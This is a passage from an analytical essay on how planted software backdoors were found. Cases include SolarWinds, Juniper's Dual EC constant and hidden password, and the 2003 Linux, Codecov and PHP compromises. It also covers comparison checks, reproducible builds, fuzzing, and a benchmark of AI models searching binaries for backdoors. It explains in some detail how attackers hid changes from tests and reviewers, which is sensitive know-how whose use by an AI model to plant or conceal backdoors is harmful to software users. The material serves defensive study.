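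The document and the phones make American involvement plausible, and perhaps likely. The evidence that the Greek government had agreed to the taps is much weaker, since it comes mainly from anonymous officials. Papageorgiou (2020) still described the perpetrators as unknown, fifteen years after the discovery.

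## SolarWinds: an alert about a newly registered phone

The security company FireEye made two discoveries in the SolarWinds case, which retellings often merge. In November 2020 an alert led FireEye to an intruder in its own network. It found the backdoor in SolarWinds' Orion software only in December, after weeks of further work. When it announced the break-in on 8 December, it still did not know how the intruder had got in.

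### From the alert to the intruder

In *Sun Stroke*, a talk on the case, Zetter described the alert about the second phone as routine and said many others would have ignored it. She credited an analyst at Mandiant, an investigations firm that FireEye had bought some years earlier, with following it up. Mandia called the alert "peculiar". When the employee denied registering the phone, FireEye knew that a stranger was using the account.

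Mandia testified in writing that FireEye identified the intrusion in late November. A later reconstruction by the magazine WIRED dates the alert to 10 November. Both dates could be right if FireEye took a while to confirm its suspicion. By WIRED's date, FireEye found the backdoor 32 days after the alert.

FireEye investigated itself as it would have investigated a client. It already had forensic software running on its network, and over 100 employees worked on the case almost around the clock. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2021), Mandia said that almost all of them had done about 10,000 hours of such work.

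FireEye learned a good deal about the intruders before it learned how they had got in. The company keeps a catalogue of evidence from 17 years of investigations, and this break-in matched none of the groups in it, which Mandia found odd. FireEye also asked Microsoft and US intelligence agencies about the internet addresses the intruders had used, and nobody had seen them before. The intruders had searched for particular people and keywords, as if someone had given them a list. They had also taken the tools FireEye uses to test its customers' defences.

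FireEye concluded that a foreign intelligence service was responsible. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later told the senators that substantial evidence pointed to Russia's foreign intelligence agency and none pointed anywhere else. Russia denied involvement. On 8 December, FireEye announced the break-in and the theft of its tools, and published more than 500 countermeasures in case anyone used the tools.

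### From the intruder to the implant

The investigators still had to explain how the intruders first got in. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives on 26 February 2021, Mandia said that the earliest evidence kept leading back to a server running Orion. According to WIRED, the evidence included an old log entry of the server contacting an unknown system. Mandia called Orion "the last place you'd look", because companies trust the software they buy. FireEye looked there only when it had run out of other leads.

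FireEye then examined the whole update, which contained over 18,000 files, including 3,500 programs. It did not have SolarWinds' source code, so its analysts converted the programs into about a million lines of assembly language, a form of the processor's instructions which people can read, but only with great effort. They found the implant in those lines. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day, with signs that other customers could search for. It also worked with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy to activate a switch in the implant's code that stopped it from running. The switch did not remove intruders who had already moved further into a victim's network.

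Mandia wrote in his testimony that FireEye took Orion apart after the announcement of 8 December. If that order is exact, the work took at most four days. Most of the effort had gone into what he told senators were thousands of hours of "investigating everything else". Searching a million lines was hard, but FireEye could do it fairly quickly once it had decided that a trusted product was worth searching. Freund, working alone and with open-source code, made the same decision about XZ within days.

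### A valid signature on an altered product

The file containing the implant carried a valid SolarWinds digital signature dated 24 March 2020, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*. The intruders had interfered with the build, the automated process that turns source code into the finished product, so their code was already in the file when SolarWinds signed it. The file therefore passed customers' checks.

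The same interference made the implant hard to see from inside SolarWinds. The intruders had not changed the source code, so a programmer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. In October 2019, they had tested the method by adding harmless code to the build, and it reached the product, apparently without anyone noticing. The backdoor went undetected for 263 days, from the signing of the first known file to FireEye's warning.

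SolarWinds had 300,000 customers, according to SecurityWeek's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails*, so the roughly 18,000 in the company's estimate were a small share. Mandia said that over 17,000 companies received the implant. The intruders then broke into about 100 companies and nine US government agencies, according to CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies*. The Wall Street Journal reported that up to 30% of the victims had not been running SolarWinds software, so the discovery of the implant explained only part of the campaign.

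Thousands of customers therefore had the implant on a server and noticed nothing. One reason, according to Communications of the ACM, is that customers tend to whitelist products like Orion, exempting them from restrictions on unknown software. Senator Ron Wyden thought the customers had been careless. SolarWinds' chief executive confirmed to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that Orion did not need an internet connection to do its job. The US tax authority had installed Orion on a server without one, so the implant there could not reach its operators.

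Mandia was unconvinced by the argument for stricter firewalls, which block unwanted connections. His company carries out more than 600 test break-ins a year, and he said a firewall had never stopped one. That is a fair reply about keeping skilled intruders out, but it doesn't fully address Wyden's point. If a server has no reason to contact the outside world, any attempt to do so is an anomaly, and someone reading a log of blocked connections might have noticed it.

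### Suspicions at three other organisations

At least three organisations noticed something wrong with an Orion server before FireEye did. The earliest known case was at the US Justice Department. WIRED reported it in 2023, citing people familiar with the matter, and *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023) reproduces the main passage.

In late May 2020 the department noticed unusual traffic between a server running a trial version of Orion and an unfamiliar system on the internet. The department asked Mandiant to find out whether someone had hacked the server, and also brought in Microsoft. The investigators suspected a direct break-in, possibly through a vulnerability in Orion, and asked SolarWinds for help, but its engineers could not find a vulnerability in their code. In July the investigators and SolarWinds stopped communicating, with the traffic still unexplained,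 and a month later the department bought Orion.

Schneier wrote that the department didn't realise what it had detected "and so ignored it". That is a bit harsh, since the department consulted the supplier and two of the best-equipped companies. The investigators seem to have been looking for the wrong kind of fault. They suspected a programming mistake that let intruders in, and the engineers may have been right that the source code contained no such mistake. If they searched only the source code, they would have found nothing. To find the backdoor, someone had to examine the finished product and consider that SolarWinds itself might have delivered the hostile code.

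The public did not hear about this for almost three years. Fortune's *justice department email accounts compromised in solarwinds cyberattack* (2021) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the department had learned of "previously unknown malicious activity" on 24 December 2020. The intruders had reached about 3% of the department's email accounts. The statement was accurate if it concerned only the email accounts, but it did not mention the investigation in May.

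The second organisation was Volexity, a security firm that was helping an American think tank. The same intruders had broken in twice before, and when they returned in June and July 2020, Volexity concluded that they had probably come in through the SolarWinds server. It did not report the case to SolarWinds because it could not tell whether they had used an unknown vulnerability or some other route. According to a Volexity passage that a reader posted under Schneier's article, the machines had been restarted several times before the firm arrived, which erased any evidence in their working memory. Volexity connected the case to the Orion backdoor in December, using the signs that FireEye had published.

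In September the security company Palo Alto Networks also found unusual activity connected with its own Orion server, according to a WIRED report quoted by ReversingLabs, which sells software for checking other software. That did not lead to the implant either.

In 2023 the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), accused SolarWinds and its head of security of misleading investors. It alleged that customers, including a federal agency, had alerted the company to malicious activity on Orion (Claims Journal, 2023). Palo Alto Networks may have been one of those customers. A judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims in July 2024 (Downes, Friedlander and colleagues, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*). The ruling was about the company's accounting controls and what it had told investors, so it does little to establish whether the customers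 gave those warnings. If they did, SolarWinds had more than one report to compare, which no single customer had.

### Why the findings stayed apart

Strange behaviour on one Orion server looks like a local problem, but the same behaviour at three otherwise unrelated organisations would have suggested that the problem was in Orion itself. Smith told the senators that information about attacks is scattered across different companies and parts of government, and that recognising an attack always requires combining it.

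Contracts created some of the silos. When Microsoft found that intruders had attacked a government agency, its contracts prohibited it from telling any other part of the government. It had to ask each affected agency to pass the news on. The agencies usually did so within a day, so the rule probably caused little delay in December, when everyone knew there was an emergency. The rule may matter more when the news is an unexplained oddity that no agency is in a hurry to discuss.

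Companies also had reasons to keep quiet. FireEye and Microsoft both concluded that no law required them to report what they had found. Mandia said that companies that spoke up could face class action lawsuits, a lower share price and bad publicity. Smith told the House hearing that about 100 companies had suffered this kind of attack, and that the three that had chosen to speak about it received "an invitation to appear as a witness under oath".

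Mandia wanted a confidential system for sharing clues quickly, separate from the public announcement of a breach. His model was the US aviation authority's system, in which pilots and controllers report safety problems anonymously and without punishment. Such a system might collect clues like Volexity's suspicion. Volexity had a probable culprit and no explanation, which was too little for a report to the supplier but would have been useful alongside the Justice Department's unexplained traffic.

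Under the proposal, a central office would receive a great many reports of odd events, nearly all of them harmless. Mandia partly conceded this weakness when Senator Marco Rubio asked him where the threshold for reporting should be. He said that this was hard, and that people who can't investigate properly may spread needless fear. Secrecy also wasn't the whole problem in 2020. The Justice Department did share its clue with Mandiant, Microsoft and SolarWinds, which were about as well placed as anyone to solve the case. Mandiant's parent company found the backdoor half a year later. There is no public evidence that its investigators in November knew about the earlier case, or that knowing would have led them to Orion sooner, although it is hard to believe that it wouldn't have helped.

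### Would someone else have found it?

Senators Mark Warner and Rubio thought the operation might still have been running in February 2021 if FireEye had not looked into the alert. Senator Susan Collins asked Mandia about this at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing, and he disagreed because he believed someone would have uncovered it over time. When he told government officials what FireEye had found, nobody was surprised, because people had sensed that something was wrong on certain networks but could not identify the cause.

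The three earlier suspicions partly support his view. The backdoor left traces, and capable people noticed them about once every two months. But none of their investigations found the backdoor, and the Justice Department bought the software after investigating it.

FireEye's discovery probably owed little to luck. The company had set up the alert and paid someone to read it. It already had its forensic software, the catalogue of old cases and a hundred experienced people it could take off other work. Hardly any other victim could have done the same. Mandia had a commercial interest in describing the intruders as formidable and his own staff as exceptional, and Wyden complained at the hearing about the impression that nothing could have stopped the intruders. But the size of the search is hard to dispute.

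All this preparation began to matter only after the intruders chose FireEye from a list of more than 17,000 possible victims and registered a phone there, which set off an alert. FireEye had not noticed the implant in its own copy of Orion. By Mandia's estimate, the intruders had first got in a couple of months before the alert and had been active for a few hours at a time on several days. If they had left FireEye alone, the implant there would probably have gone unnoticed like the others.

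The intruders were targeting security and technology companies, so their choice of FireEye was not pure chance, and the more such companies they attacked, the more likely it was that one would catch them. Of about 100 victims, including Microsoft, one traced the intrusion to Orion. If each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the probability that at least one would succeed was about 63%. With only ten victims, it would have been about 10%. One success is too little to estimate the odds reliably, and some of the victims did not have Orion. Still, the calculation suggests that the scale of the campaign did as much to expose the backdoor as any one company's defences.

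## Juniper: a code review that found changes no outside test could show

Freund, Ericsson's technicians and FireEye's analysts all started from something that had visibly gone wrong. Juniper says it made its discovery by reviewing code. The reviewers found two planted changes in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. One of the changes had no effect that customers could notice.

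Worrall, Juniper's chief information officer, announced the discovery on 17 December 2015 and urged customers to install the repaired software as soon as possible. The unauthorised code could let a knowledgeable attacker take over a firewall. It could also expose traffic on a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that companies use to link offices and staff over the internet. According to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), NetScreen's customers included major banks, nine of the ten top telecoms companies and the US Defense Department.

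### An unexplained review

Worrall called the review "recent" and "internal" but did not say why Juniper had carried it out. The company has added very little since. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, complained that Juniper had failed or refused to give further details even after a congressional hearing. In June 2020 Senator Wyden and other members of Congress wrote to ask for the results of the company's investigation. *U.S. Senators and Members of Congress probe Juniper Networks* (blog.cyberwar.nl, 2020) reproduces their letter.

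Juniper Networks (2020) replied that an attacker had got into a company network and could read and change the ScreenOS source code there, bypassing the measures that protected the code's integrity. It withheld details that might "compromise Juniper proprietary information" and again did not say what had prompted the review. The NSA told Wyden's office in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report on the affair, but later said it could not find the document, according to CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*.

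Juniper has not said why it reviewed the code, and the lessons of the case depend on the reason. If its staff routinely reviewed old code, then a routine audit caught a backdoor that hardly anything else could have caught. If a customer had reported something odd, or an intelligence agency had passed on a warning, the audit was only the last stage of an investigation, as it was when FireEye analyzed Orion. A reader commenting on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, Cryptography Engineering, wondered whether the NSA had found that it could no longer read Juniper traffic. There is no evidence for that, but Juniper has published nothing that rules it out.

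Even the extent of the tampering was unclear at first. Juniper's advisory listed one range of affected releases. The security company Rapid7 (2015) searched the older releases in that range for the master password and could not find it, and Juniper's update of 20 December gave a narrower range for the password. Perhaps the reviewers had not yet traced the history of what they had found, or Juniper wrote the advisory in a hurry.

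### A constant and a password

Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders cannot predict. A device produces them with a random number generator, a program that expands a small secret into a long stream of numbers that look random. ScreenOS had contained a generator called Dual EC since 2008. The NSA designed Dual EC, and NIST made it a US standard in 2006.

Dual EC uses two fixed, public values, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve, where some calculations are easy to do but very hard to reverse. The points are related by a number d, where P = dQ. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to work out d from P and Q, but someone who chooses Q can choose it so that they know d. They can then predict everything the generator will produce after seeing only a little of its raw output. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. Documents that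 Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strongly suggested that the NSA had intended it.

The intruders replaced Juniper's Q with another value and changed the expected answer in the generator's self-test to match. No one has found any other changes they made to the encryption code. Whoever chose the new Q could presumably decrypt VPN traffic they recorded. Green argued that the intruders had taken over a weakness already in the product.

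The other, much cruder change was a fixed password disguised as debugging code. Anyone who knew it could log in remotely as an administrator, as with the InterBase account. The security company Fox-IT said it had found the password in six hours, according to the cryptographer Adam Langley's blog post *Juniper* (ImperialViolet, 2015).

Checkoway and colleagues found the new constant in releases from August 2012 onwards. They date the password to before April 2013, but warn that their sources do not agree precisely on any date. Rapid7 dated the password to a release in late 2013, and Bloomberg's sources said 2014. In January 2016 the researchers had also said 2014, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Juniper Networks will drop code tied to National Security Agency*, a Reuters report. A date after April 2013 therefore seems more likely, though only Juniper's records could settle it.

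The constant went undetected for about three years and four months, counting from August 2012 to the announcement, in as many as 13 numbered releases. The true figure is a little lower because Juniper's reviewers found the change before the announcement, but Juniper never said when. The password went undetected for at least one year and at most two years and eight months.

### Why testing could not reveal the constant

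Replacing Q had no side effects that a customer could notice, because the generator does the same work whichever value it uses. Dual EC was slow, taking roughly 125 times as long as ScreenOS's previous generator in a test described by Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*. But it had been slow since 2008, so a customer measuring performance in 2012 would have seen no change.

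Checkoway and colleagues' main point is that the altered generator's output also looks just as random as the original's to anyone who does not know d. A customer could have recorded a firewall's output for years, and Juniper could have run any statistical test, without learning that someone had replaced the constant. The researchers contrast this with a mistake in Debian's version of OpenSSL between 2006 and 2008, which made encryption keys guessable and which people discovered by testing.

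A patient observer could still have inferred from either of two oddities in a firewall's traffic that it used Dual EC, but not whose Q it contained. Dual EC's output has a slight statistical bias, which would show up after tens or hundreds of thousands of connections. A bug in ScreenOS also kept certain bytes from ever being zero.

Use of the backdoor was just as hard to see, because an attacker could record encrypted traffic elsewhere on the network and decrypt it later without touching the firewall. Juniper warned in its advisory, quoted in CERT Coordination Center's *Juniper ScreenOS contains multiple vulnerabilities* (2015), that there was "no way to detect that this vulnerability was exploited". A login with the master password left a small record, but Juniper cautioned that a skilled intruder could delete it.

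Worrall's statement that Juniper had received no reports of exploitation is therefore weak evidence that nobody used either backdoor. NIST's *CVE-2015-7755*, a database entry on the password, notes that the US government added the vulnerability to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in October 2025. That doesn't show that the original intruders used the password, because it had been public since December 2015.

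Reading the code would not have been enough either. Checkoway and colleagues explain that a maliciously chosen Q normally looks the same as a random one, so a reviewer who reached the right line would have seen a long number where one was expected. To recognise it as wrong, the reviewer would have needed to know which number should have been there, perhaps from an older release or the project's change history. Juniper has not said how its own reviewers noticed the change.

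Outsiders could easily make that comparison once Juniper published the repaired versions. They worked largely in public on Twitter, and Langley recorded how they did it. They compared the text in the old and new versions and saw a change in one long number, which came right after the standard constants of a well-known elliptic curve. Ralf-Philipp Weinmann, one of the researchers, then found an error message that mentioned an elliptic-curve random number generator, and a page on Juniper's website confirmed that the firewalls used Dual EC.

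By 19 December, two days after the announcement, they had a good explanation. Anyone could have found the changed number three years earlier by comparing the 2012 releases in the same way, but no one would have had a particular reason to look. Without Juniper's warning, anyone who did look might have taken the new number for ordinary maintenance.

### The safeguard that never ran

Juniper knew about the doubts over Dual EC. In October 2013, after the Snowden leaks, it published an article explaining why its firewalls should be safe. The firewalls used Juniper's own Q instead of the one in the standard, and they passed Dual EC's output through another generator, X9.31, so that no raw output would be exposed.

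Neither protection existed by then. Intruders had replaced Juniper's constant Q in current releases, and X9.31 never ran in the default configuration because of a programming error from 2008. If someone had compared the Q in the current release with Juniper's original, the company could have found the backdoor 26 months before announcing it. This was probably the best missed opportunity, because the article was about that constant.

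The formal evaluation of ScreenOS also missed the error with X9.31. In August 2009 ScreenOS received a joint US and Canadian certificate under FIPS, the government standards for encryption. Checkoway and colleagues criticise the accredited laboratory that evaluated it for certifying the software with X9.31 as its generator without noticing that X9.31 never ran. In the laboratory's partial defence, Juniper had not disclosed Dual EC in its application, according to the letter from Congress.

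An evaluation in 2009 could not have found a change made in 2012, but it could have made that change useless. The publicly known attacks on Dual EC need its raw output, so replacing Q would have gained the intruders nothing if X9.31 had been working.

Juniper had followed the recommended practices of the time. It used a certified algorithm, checked the output against known answers and added a safeguard in case the algorithm was weak. But a known-answer test only confirms that a generator's output matches a list of expected numbers, and the intruders had changed the list.

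After the announcement, several experienced researchers studied the routine, knowing that it probably contained a bug, and still missed the bug until their colleague Willem Pinckaers pointed it out. The routine shared a counter with another part of the program, which set the counter to its final value before X9.31 could start. Someone who read the routine by itself would have concluded that it worked. Checkoway and colleagues therefore recommend writing encryption code so that a reader can understand each part without knowing the rest.

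Nobody has established whether the 2008 arrangement was a planted backdoor. Bloomberg reports that the Defense Department tied some future contracts to the use of Dual EC, and that Juniper's engineers added it despite knowing about the suspicions. According to CyberScoop, Juniper told Congress only that it had added Dual EC "at the request of a customer". A single release introduced Dual EC, the error that disabled X9.31, and several other changes that made the weakness practical to exploit.

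Checkoway and colleagues attribute these changes to "deliberate design decisions, accidents, and oversights" by Juniper's developers. The case fits Thomas and Francillon's category of deniable backdoors fairly well, since nobody can determine from the program alone whether someone planned the combination of changes. Juniper has not explained how it generated its original Q, so outsiders can't tell whether anybody knew the corresponding d.

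### Break-ins mistaken for theft

Juniper seems to have had two more direct warnings. Bloomberg, citing two people involved in the company's investigation and an internal document, reported that Juniper detected intruders in its network in 2012 and again in 2014. The intruders got into the email system and took data from infected computers, including a file of ScreenOS source code from an engineer's machine in 2012. Juniper concluded that the break-ins were unrelated attempts to steal trade secrets and had done little harm. It reported them to the FBI and the Defense Department but played down their importance.

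Juniper missed that the intruders of 2012 had returned soon afterwards, reached a server where the company prepared new versions of ScreenOS, and changed Q. The mistake is understandable, because stolen source code suggests theft rather than tampering. But Juniper knew which product had interested the intruders, and it could have checked whether its own copy of that code had been changed. The Justice Department's investigation of Orion went wrong in a similar way.

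Bloomberg's account relies on anonymous sources and a document it did not publish, and Juniper declined to answer its specific questions. The account also links the password to the 2014 break-in, which cannot be right if the password was already in an April 2013 release. According to the same sources, Juniper's investigation, with help from Mandiant, blamed APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Juniper has publicly mentioned only a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit", and China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence.

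### An inadequate first repair

The repaired versions of December 2015 removed the password and restored Juniper's Q from 2008. They still used Dual EC, and X9.31 still did not run. If anyone had known the d behind the original Q, the repair gave them back the access the intruders had taken over.

Worrall (2016), in *Advancing the Security of Juniper Products*, defended this repair on 8 January but promised to replace both generators. The day before, the outside researchers had presented their findings at Stanford University. By early April, about sixteen weeks after the first announcement, Juniper had released another version that, according to CISA's *Juniper Releases Update for ScreenOS* (2016), addressed problems with the earlier encryption methods.

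Juniper also searched for other tampering, with help from an outside security organisation. In Junos, its main operating system, the reviewers concentrated on "hot spots" such as VPN, encryption and login code, where they might expect tampering like that found in ScreenOS. They also inspected Juniper's build systems. They reported finding no more unauthorised code. Starting with the hot spots was sensible, but this search could easily miss a different sort of backdoor elsewhere in the code.

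### One successful audit

Juniper's review shows that an audit can find a backdoor with no outward symptoms. Apart from a tip-off, little else seems likely to have worked. The auditors also had to examine the right material. Juniper's intruders, unlike those at SolarWinds, had changed the source code, so reading it could reveal the change.

We can learn much less from the case about how often audits succeed. Juniper has not published how many times its staff reviewed ScreenOS between 2012 and 2015, how much of the code they read or how long the successful review took. That review may have been the first serious attempt, or it may have followed several that failed. Other companies' records would not help much, because a review that misses a backdoor produces the same clean report as a review of code that has none. To measure a success rate, someone has to plant faults and count how many the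 auditors find, as researchers have begun to do with AI models.

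## Comparing copies and searching code by machine

Outside researchers explained Juniper's backdoor by comparing two versions of the same software. In this method, someone compares the copy in use with a trusted reference copy and investigates every difference, so they don't need to know in advance what a backdoor looks like. The method has exposed planted code at least three times.

### Three mismatches

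In 2003 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, kept their code in a system called BitKeeper, and a separate server held a copy in another system, CVS. *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, reports that on 5 November Larry McVoy noticed a change in the CVS copy that had no link to a record of approval. Every genuine change had such a link, so this one "stood out immediately", according to Corbet, quoted in InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013). The change was not in BitKeeper, and someone had apparently broken into the CVS server to insert it. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Back-Door Hack Attempt Discovered* (2003) credits the discovery to the scripts that copied code from BitKeeper to CVS, so McVoy may have been following up an automatic report. The change had been there for about a day.

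When a reader asked about the changed lines, McVoy (2003) posted them in *BK2CVS problem*, and other readers realised that the lines would give a program full control of the machine. "Good eyes, I missed that," McVoy replied, in an exchange that Scott Robert Ladd quoted later that day. The two lines resembled an error check with a common typing mistake, so a reviewer who saw only them might well have approved them. But the function they were in had no reason to change a user's identity, which InfoQ took as clear evidence of intent.

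Codecov sells a service that measures how much of a program its automated tests cover. Its customers ran a Codecov script inside their own build systems, where it could read passwords and keys. An intruder began altering the script on 31 January 2021, according to *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The change went undetected until 1 April, 60 days later, when a customer computed the script's checksum, saw that it differed from the one on GitHub, and emailed the company, as Codecov (2021) recounts in its post-mortem.

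Any other customer could have made the same check on the first day. Stinner (2021) pointed out in *Code coverage on the CI* that Python's developers had been running the script without checking it, even though the documentation explained how to.

For PHP, a programming language behind many websites, the reference was the previous version of the code. In March 2021 Nikita Popov (2021), one of its maintainers, announced that someone had added two malicious changes to the official source code, under his name and that of PHP's creator, Rasmus Lerdorf. PHP's developers routinely review changes after they go in. They found the first one within a couple of hours and removed it right away because it was obviously malicious. They took longer to learn how it had got there. Popov first suspected a break-in at the code server, but *PHP’s Git Server Compromised* (2021) records that he changed his mind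 about a week later, after logs showed that someone had signed in with a password.

| Case | Trusted reference | Who compared | Time undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, 2003 | The main code store | Scripts, then McVoy | About a day |
| Codecov, 2021 | A checksum on GitHub | One customer, by choice | 60 days |
| PHP, 2021 | The previous version | Developers, as a routine | A couple of hours (first change) |

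The Linux and PHP developers routinely compared copies of their code, while Codecov relied on a customer to do it, which probably explains most of the difference in how quickly the changes were found. None of the three discoveries needed much luck. But the intruders seem to have been outsiders who could change the code but not the reference it was checked against. Jia Tan, who published XZ's releases, was in a much stronger position.

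### Reproducible builds

Comparing source code cannot reveal tampering that happens during the build, as it did at SolarWinds. Reproducible builds extend the comparison to the finished program. If two people compile the same source under the same conditions, they should get identical files. Independent parties can then check a published program by rebuilding it, and any difference means that something went wrong in one of the builds. Many programs fail this test for harmless reasons, such as a date stored in the file, and their developers have to remove that variation first. SolarWinds could have run the test on Orion with a second build system that the intruders hadn't reached, but its customers could not, because they did not have the source code.

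This basic test would not have caught the XZ backdoor, because everyone who compiled Tan's release for the same system would have got matching copies of the backdoored library. Malka (2025) looked for a check that would have worked in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*. Malka is a developer of NixOS, a Linux distribution that had also shipped the malicious version.

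Part of the backdoor was only in XZ's packaged release, so the obvious check is to compare the release with the public repository. Malka argues that this doesn't work well in practice. Honest maintainers often add files to their releases, such as manual pages and ready-made build scripts, and Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, regards this as a feature. The check would therefore flag many honest projects, and its warnings would soon stop being useful.

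Malka therefore proposed building XZ twice, once from the release and once from GitHub's automatic snapshot of the repository, and comparing the two libraries. An extra manual page does not change the library, so a mismatch would be a serious warning. NixOS has to build XZ from the release first, because the tools for building from the snapshot depend on XZ. Once it has those tools, it can build XZ again from the snapshot.

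When Malka tried this on the backdoored version 5.6.1, the two libraries were identical, because the backdoor installed itself only on systems that met certain conditions and NixOS did not meet them. He then changed a setting to activate it, and the libraries differed. The one from the release contained extra functions and was 258 kilobytes, while the other was 210. Malka admits that his title is "a little bit catchy", since the check would have found nothing on NixOS. If Debian or Fedora, which the backdoor targeted, had been running the check, it would probably have worked there without anyone having to notice odd processor use.

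False alarms look manageable too. Malka rebuilt NixOS's basic set of tools as it stood at 17 points between 2017 and 2023, and XZ was reproducible every time. In 12 of the 17 sets, one or two other packages were not, but these tended to be the same ones for years, so the distribution could leave them out. PostgreSQL, Freund's project, adopted a different safeguard by making its packaging step reproducible, so anyone can confirm that a release comes from the public source.

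### When the reference is wrong

A comparison can't reveal tampering that is in both copies. If Tan had put the whole XZ backdoor in the public repository, as Freund thought possible, both of Malka's builds would have included it and matched. Juniper's self-test failed in a similar way, and the checksums in Athens may have too.

Ken Thompson described the most troubling version of this problem in his Turing Award lecture. A tampered compiler could add a backdoor to the programs it translates, including new versions of itself, even though all the source code was clean. Two people who used that compiler would get identical programs with the same backdoor. Malka acknowledges his check has this weakness, because the first, untrusted copy of XZ helps to build the second. He assumes such an attack would be too complex to worry about, which seems reasonable for XZ.

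Developers can also reduce how much code they have to trust. The developers of Guix, a distribution similar to NixOS, have introduced a starting program of only 357 bytes, from which they build their other tools in stages. A person can check a program that small by hand, but a modern compiler is far too large for that.

### Searching for a trigger

Often an auditor has no clean copy to compare with. The buyer of a router, for example, gets only the firmware the manufacturer installed. The auditor then has to search the program itself. One way to automate this is fuzzing, which runs the program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. Fuzzers usually detect crashes, but a well-made backdoor doesn't crash the program.

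*ROSA* presents a tool of the same name that looks for inconsistent behaviour instead. A server should treat all wrong passwords in much the same way, so a wrong password that makes it start a new program warrants investigation. The tool spends the first minute collecting typical inputs. It then generates new inputs and pairs each with the typical input that takes the most similar path through the program. It reports a pair if the two inputs cause the program to make different kinds of requests to the operating system.

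The researchers tested ROSA on 17 backdoors, the largest collection anyone had used for such a test. Seven were authentic, from router firmware and from attacks on open-source projects, including PHP. The other ten were artificial, mostly made by a researcher who hadn't helped develop the tool. In 180 runs of eight hours each, ROSA found the backdoor 156 times, or 87%, and took an hour and a half on average. An expert had to check about seven suspicious behaviours per backdoor, at roughly two minutes each. An older tool called STRINGER found only four of the 17 and gave the expert an average of 308 items to check.

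All 24 failures happened because the fuzzer never produced an input that triggered the backdoor. Whenever the fuzzer did trigger a backdoor, ROSA detected it. ROSA never found one router backdoor with the standard starting inputs, but it found that backdoor in seven of ten runs after the researchers supplied inputs aimed at web addresses, where a backdoor was likely to be hidden.

The researchers left XZ, the best-known backdoor of recent years, out of the test because its trigger requires the attackers' secret key, which no fuzzer could guess in a reasonable time. The 87% therefore applies only to backdoors that a machine can set off by trying inputs.

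### AI models and compiled programs

An AI model can look for a backdoor by reading the program, without triggering anything, so a secret key is less of an obstacle. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can do this with BinaryAudit, a set of tasks based on open-source network software such as web servers. They planted backdoors and gave the models the compiled programs, but not the source code, along with the tools that human analysts use to reconstruct a program's logic. In most tasks, the model had to say whether there was a backdoor and, if so, which function contained it. The backdoors were fairly crude, and a skilled analyst could have spotted them without much trouble.

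In February 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, found one backdoor in a web server within five minutes. It identified a server library that could run system commands, traced the function that ran them, and found that the commands came from visitors' requests.

Opus 4.6 failed to recognize an even more obvious backdoor in a program that assigns network addresses. It found the right function and identified that the function ran a command, but classified this as a normal feature without checking where the command came from. Fedora's developers had made a similar mistake with XZ, but the project's maintainer had given them a plausible explanation.

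False alarms were a bigger problem. When a program was clean, the models reported a nonexistent backdoor or other problem 28% of the time. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool would need a rate below 0.001%, because nearly all programs are clean. *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the ranking published by Quesma, the company behind the test, lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with a 49% detection rate and a 17% false alarm rate. If one program in 10,000 contains a backdoor, scanning 10,000 programs with that model would produce about 1,700 false alarms and have a roughly even chance of finding the real backdoor.

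One version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did much better, with 46% detection and no false alarms. But the benchmark has only 33 tasks, so the model's actual false-alarm rate could still be several per cent. The ranking includes only models up to early 2026, and much stronger ones have come out since.

### Cheap searches for ordinary flaws

AI has made it easier to search source code for mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) reported that an AI tool flagged over 100 bugs in Stenberg's code, which people and conventional tools had already reviewed several times. In October 2026 an OpenAI model found a flaw in code that much of the web relies on. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) ranks it among the most consequential security discoveries by AI so far. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used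 two free AI models to find, in six hours, a critical flaw in an add-on used by more than 40,000 websites.

Thoroughness may matter more than the model's ability. PentesterLab (2026) summarises a test in which Eddie Zhang tried several AI tools on an unpublished flaw. One autonomous tool ran for almost 12 hours without finding it, and leading models found it inconsistently. A model running on a local computer found it every time, because a simple program made it go through the code file by file. Machines can increasingly read all of the code, which human auditors rarely have time to do.

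*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws. The evidence on finding them is less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models with the same funding might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

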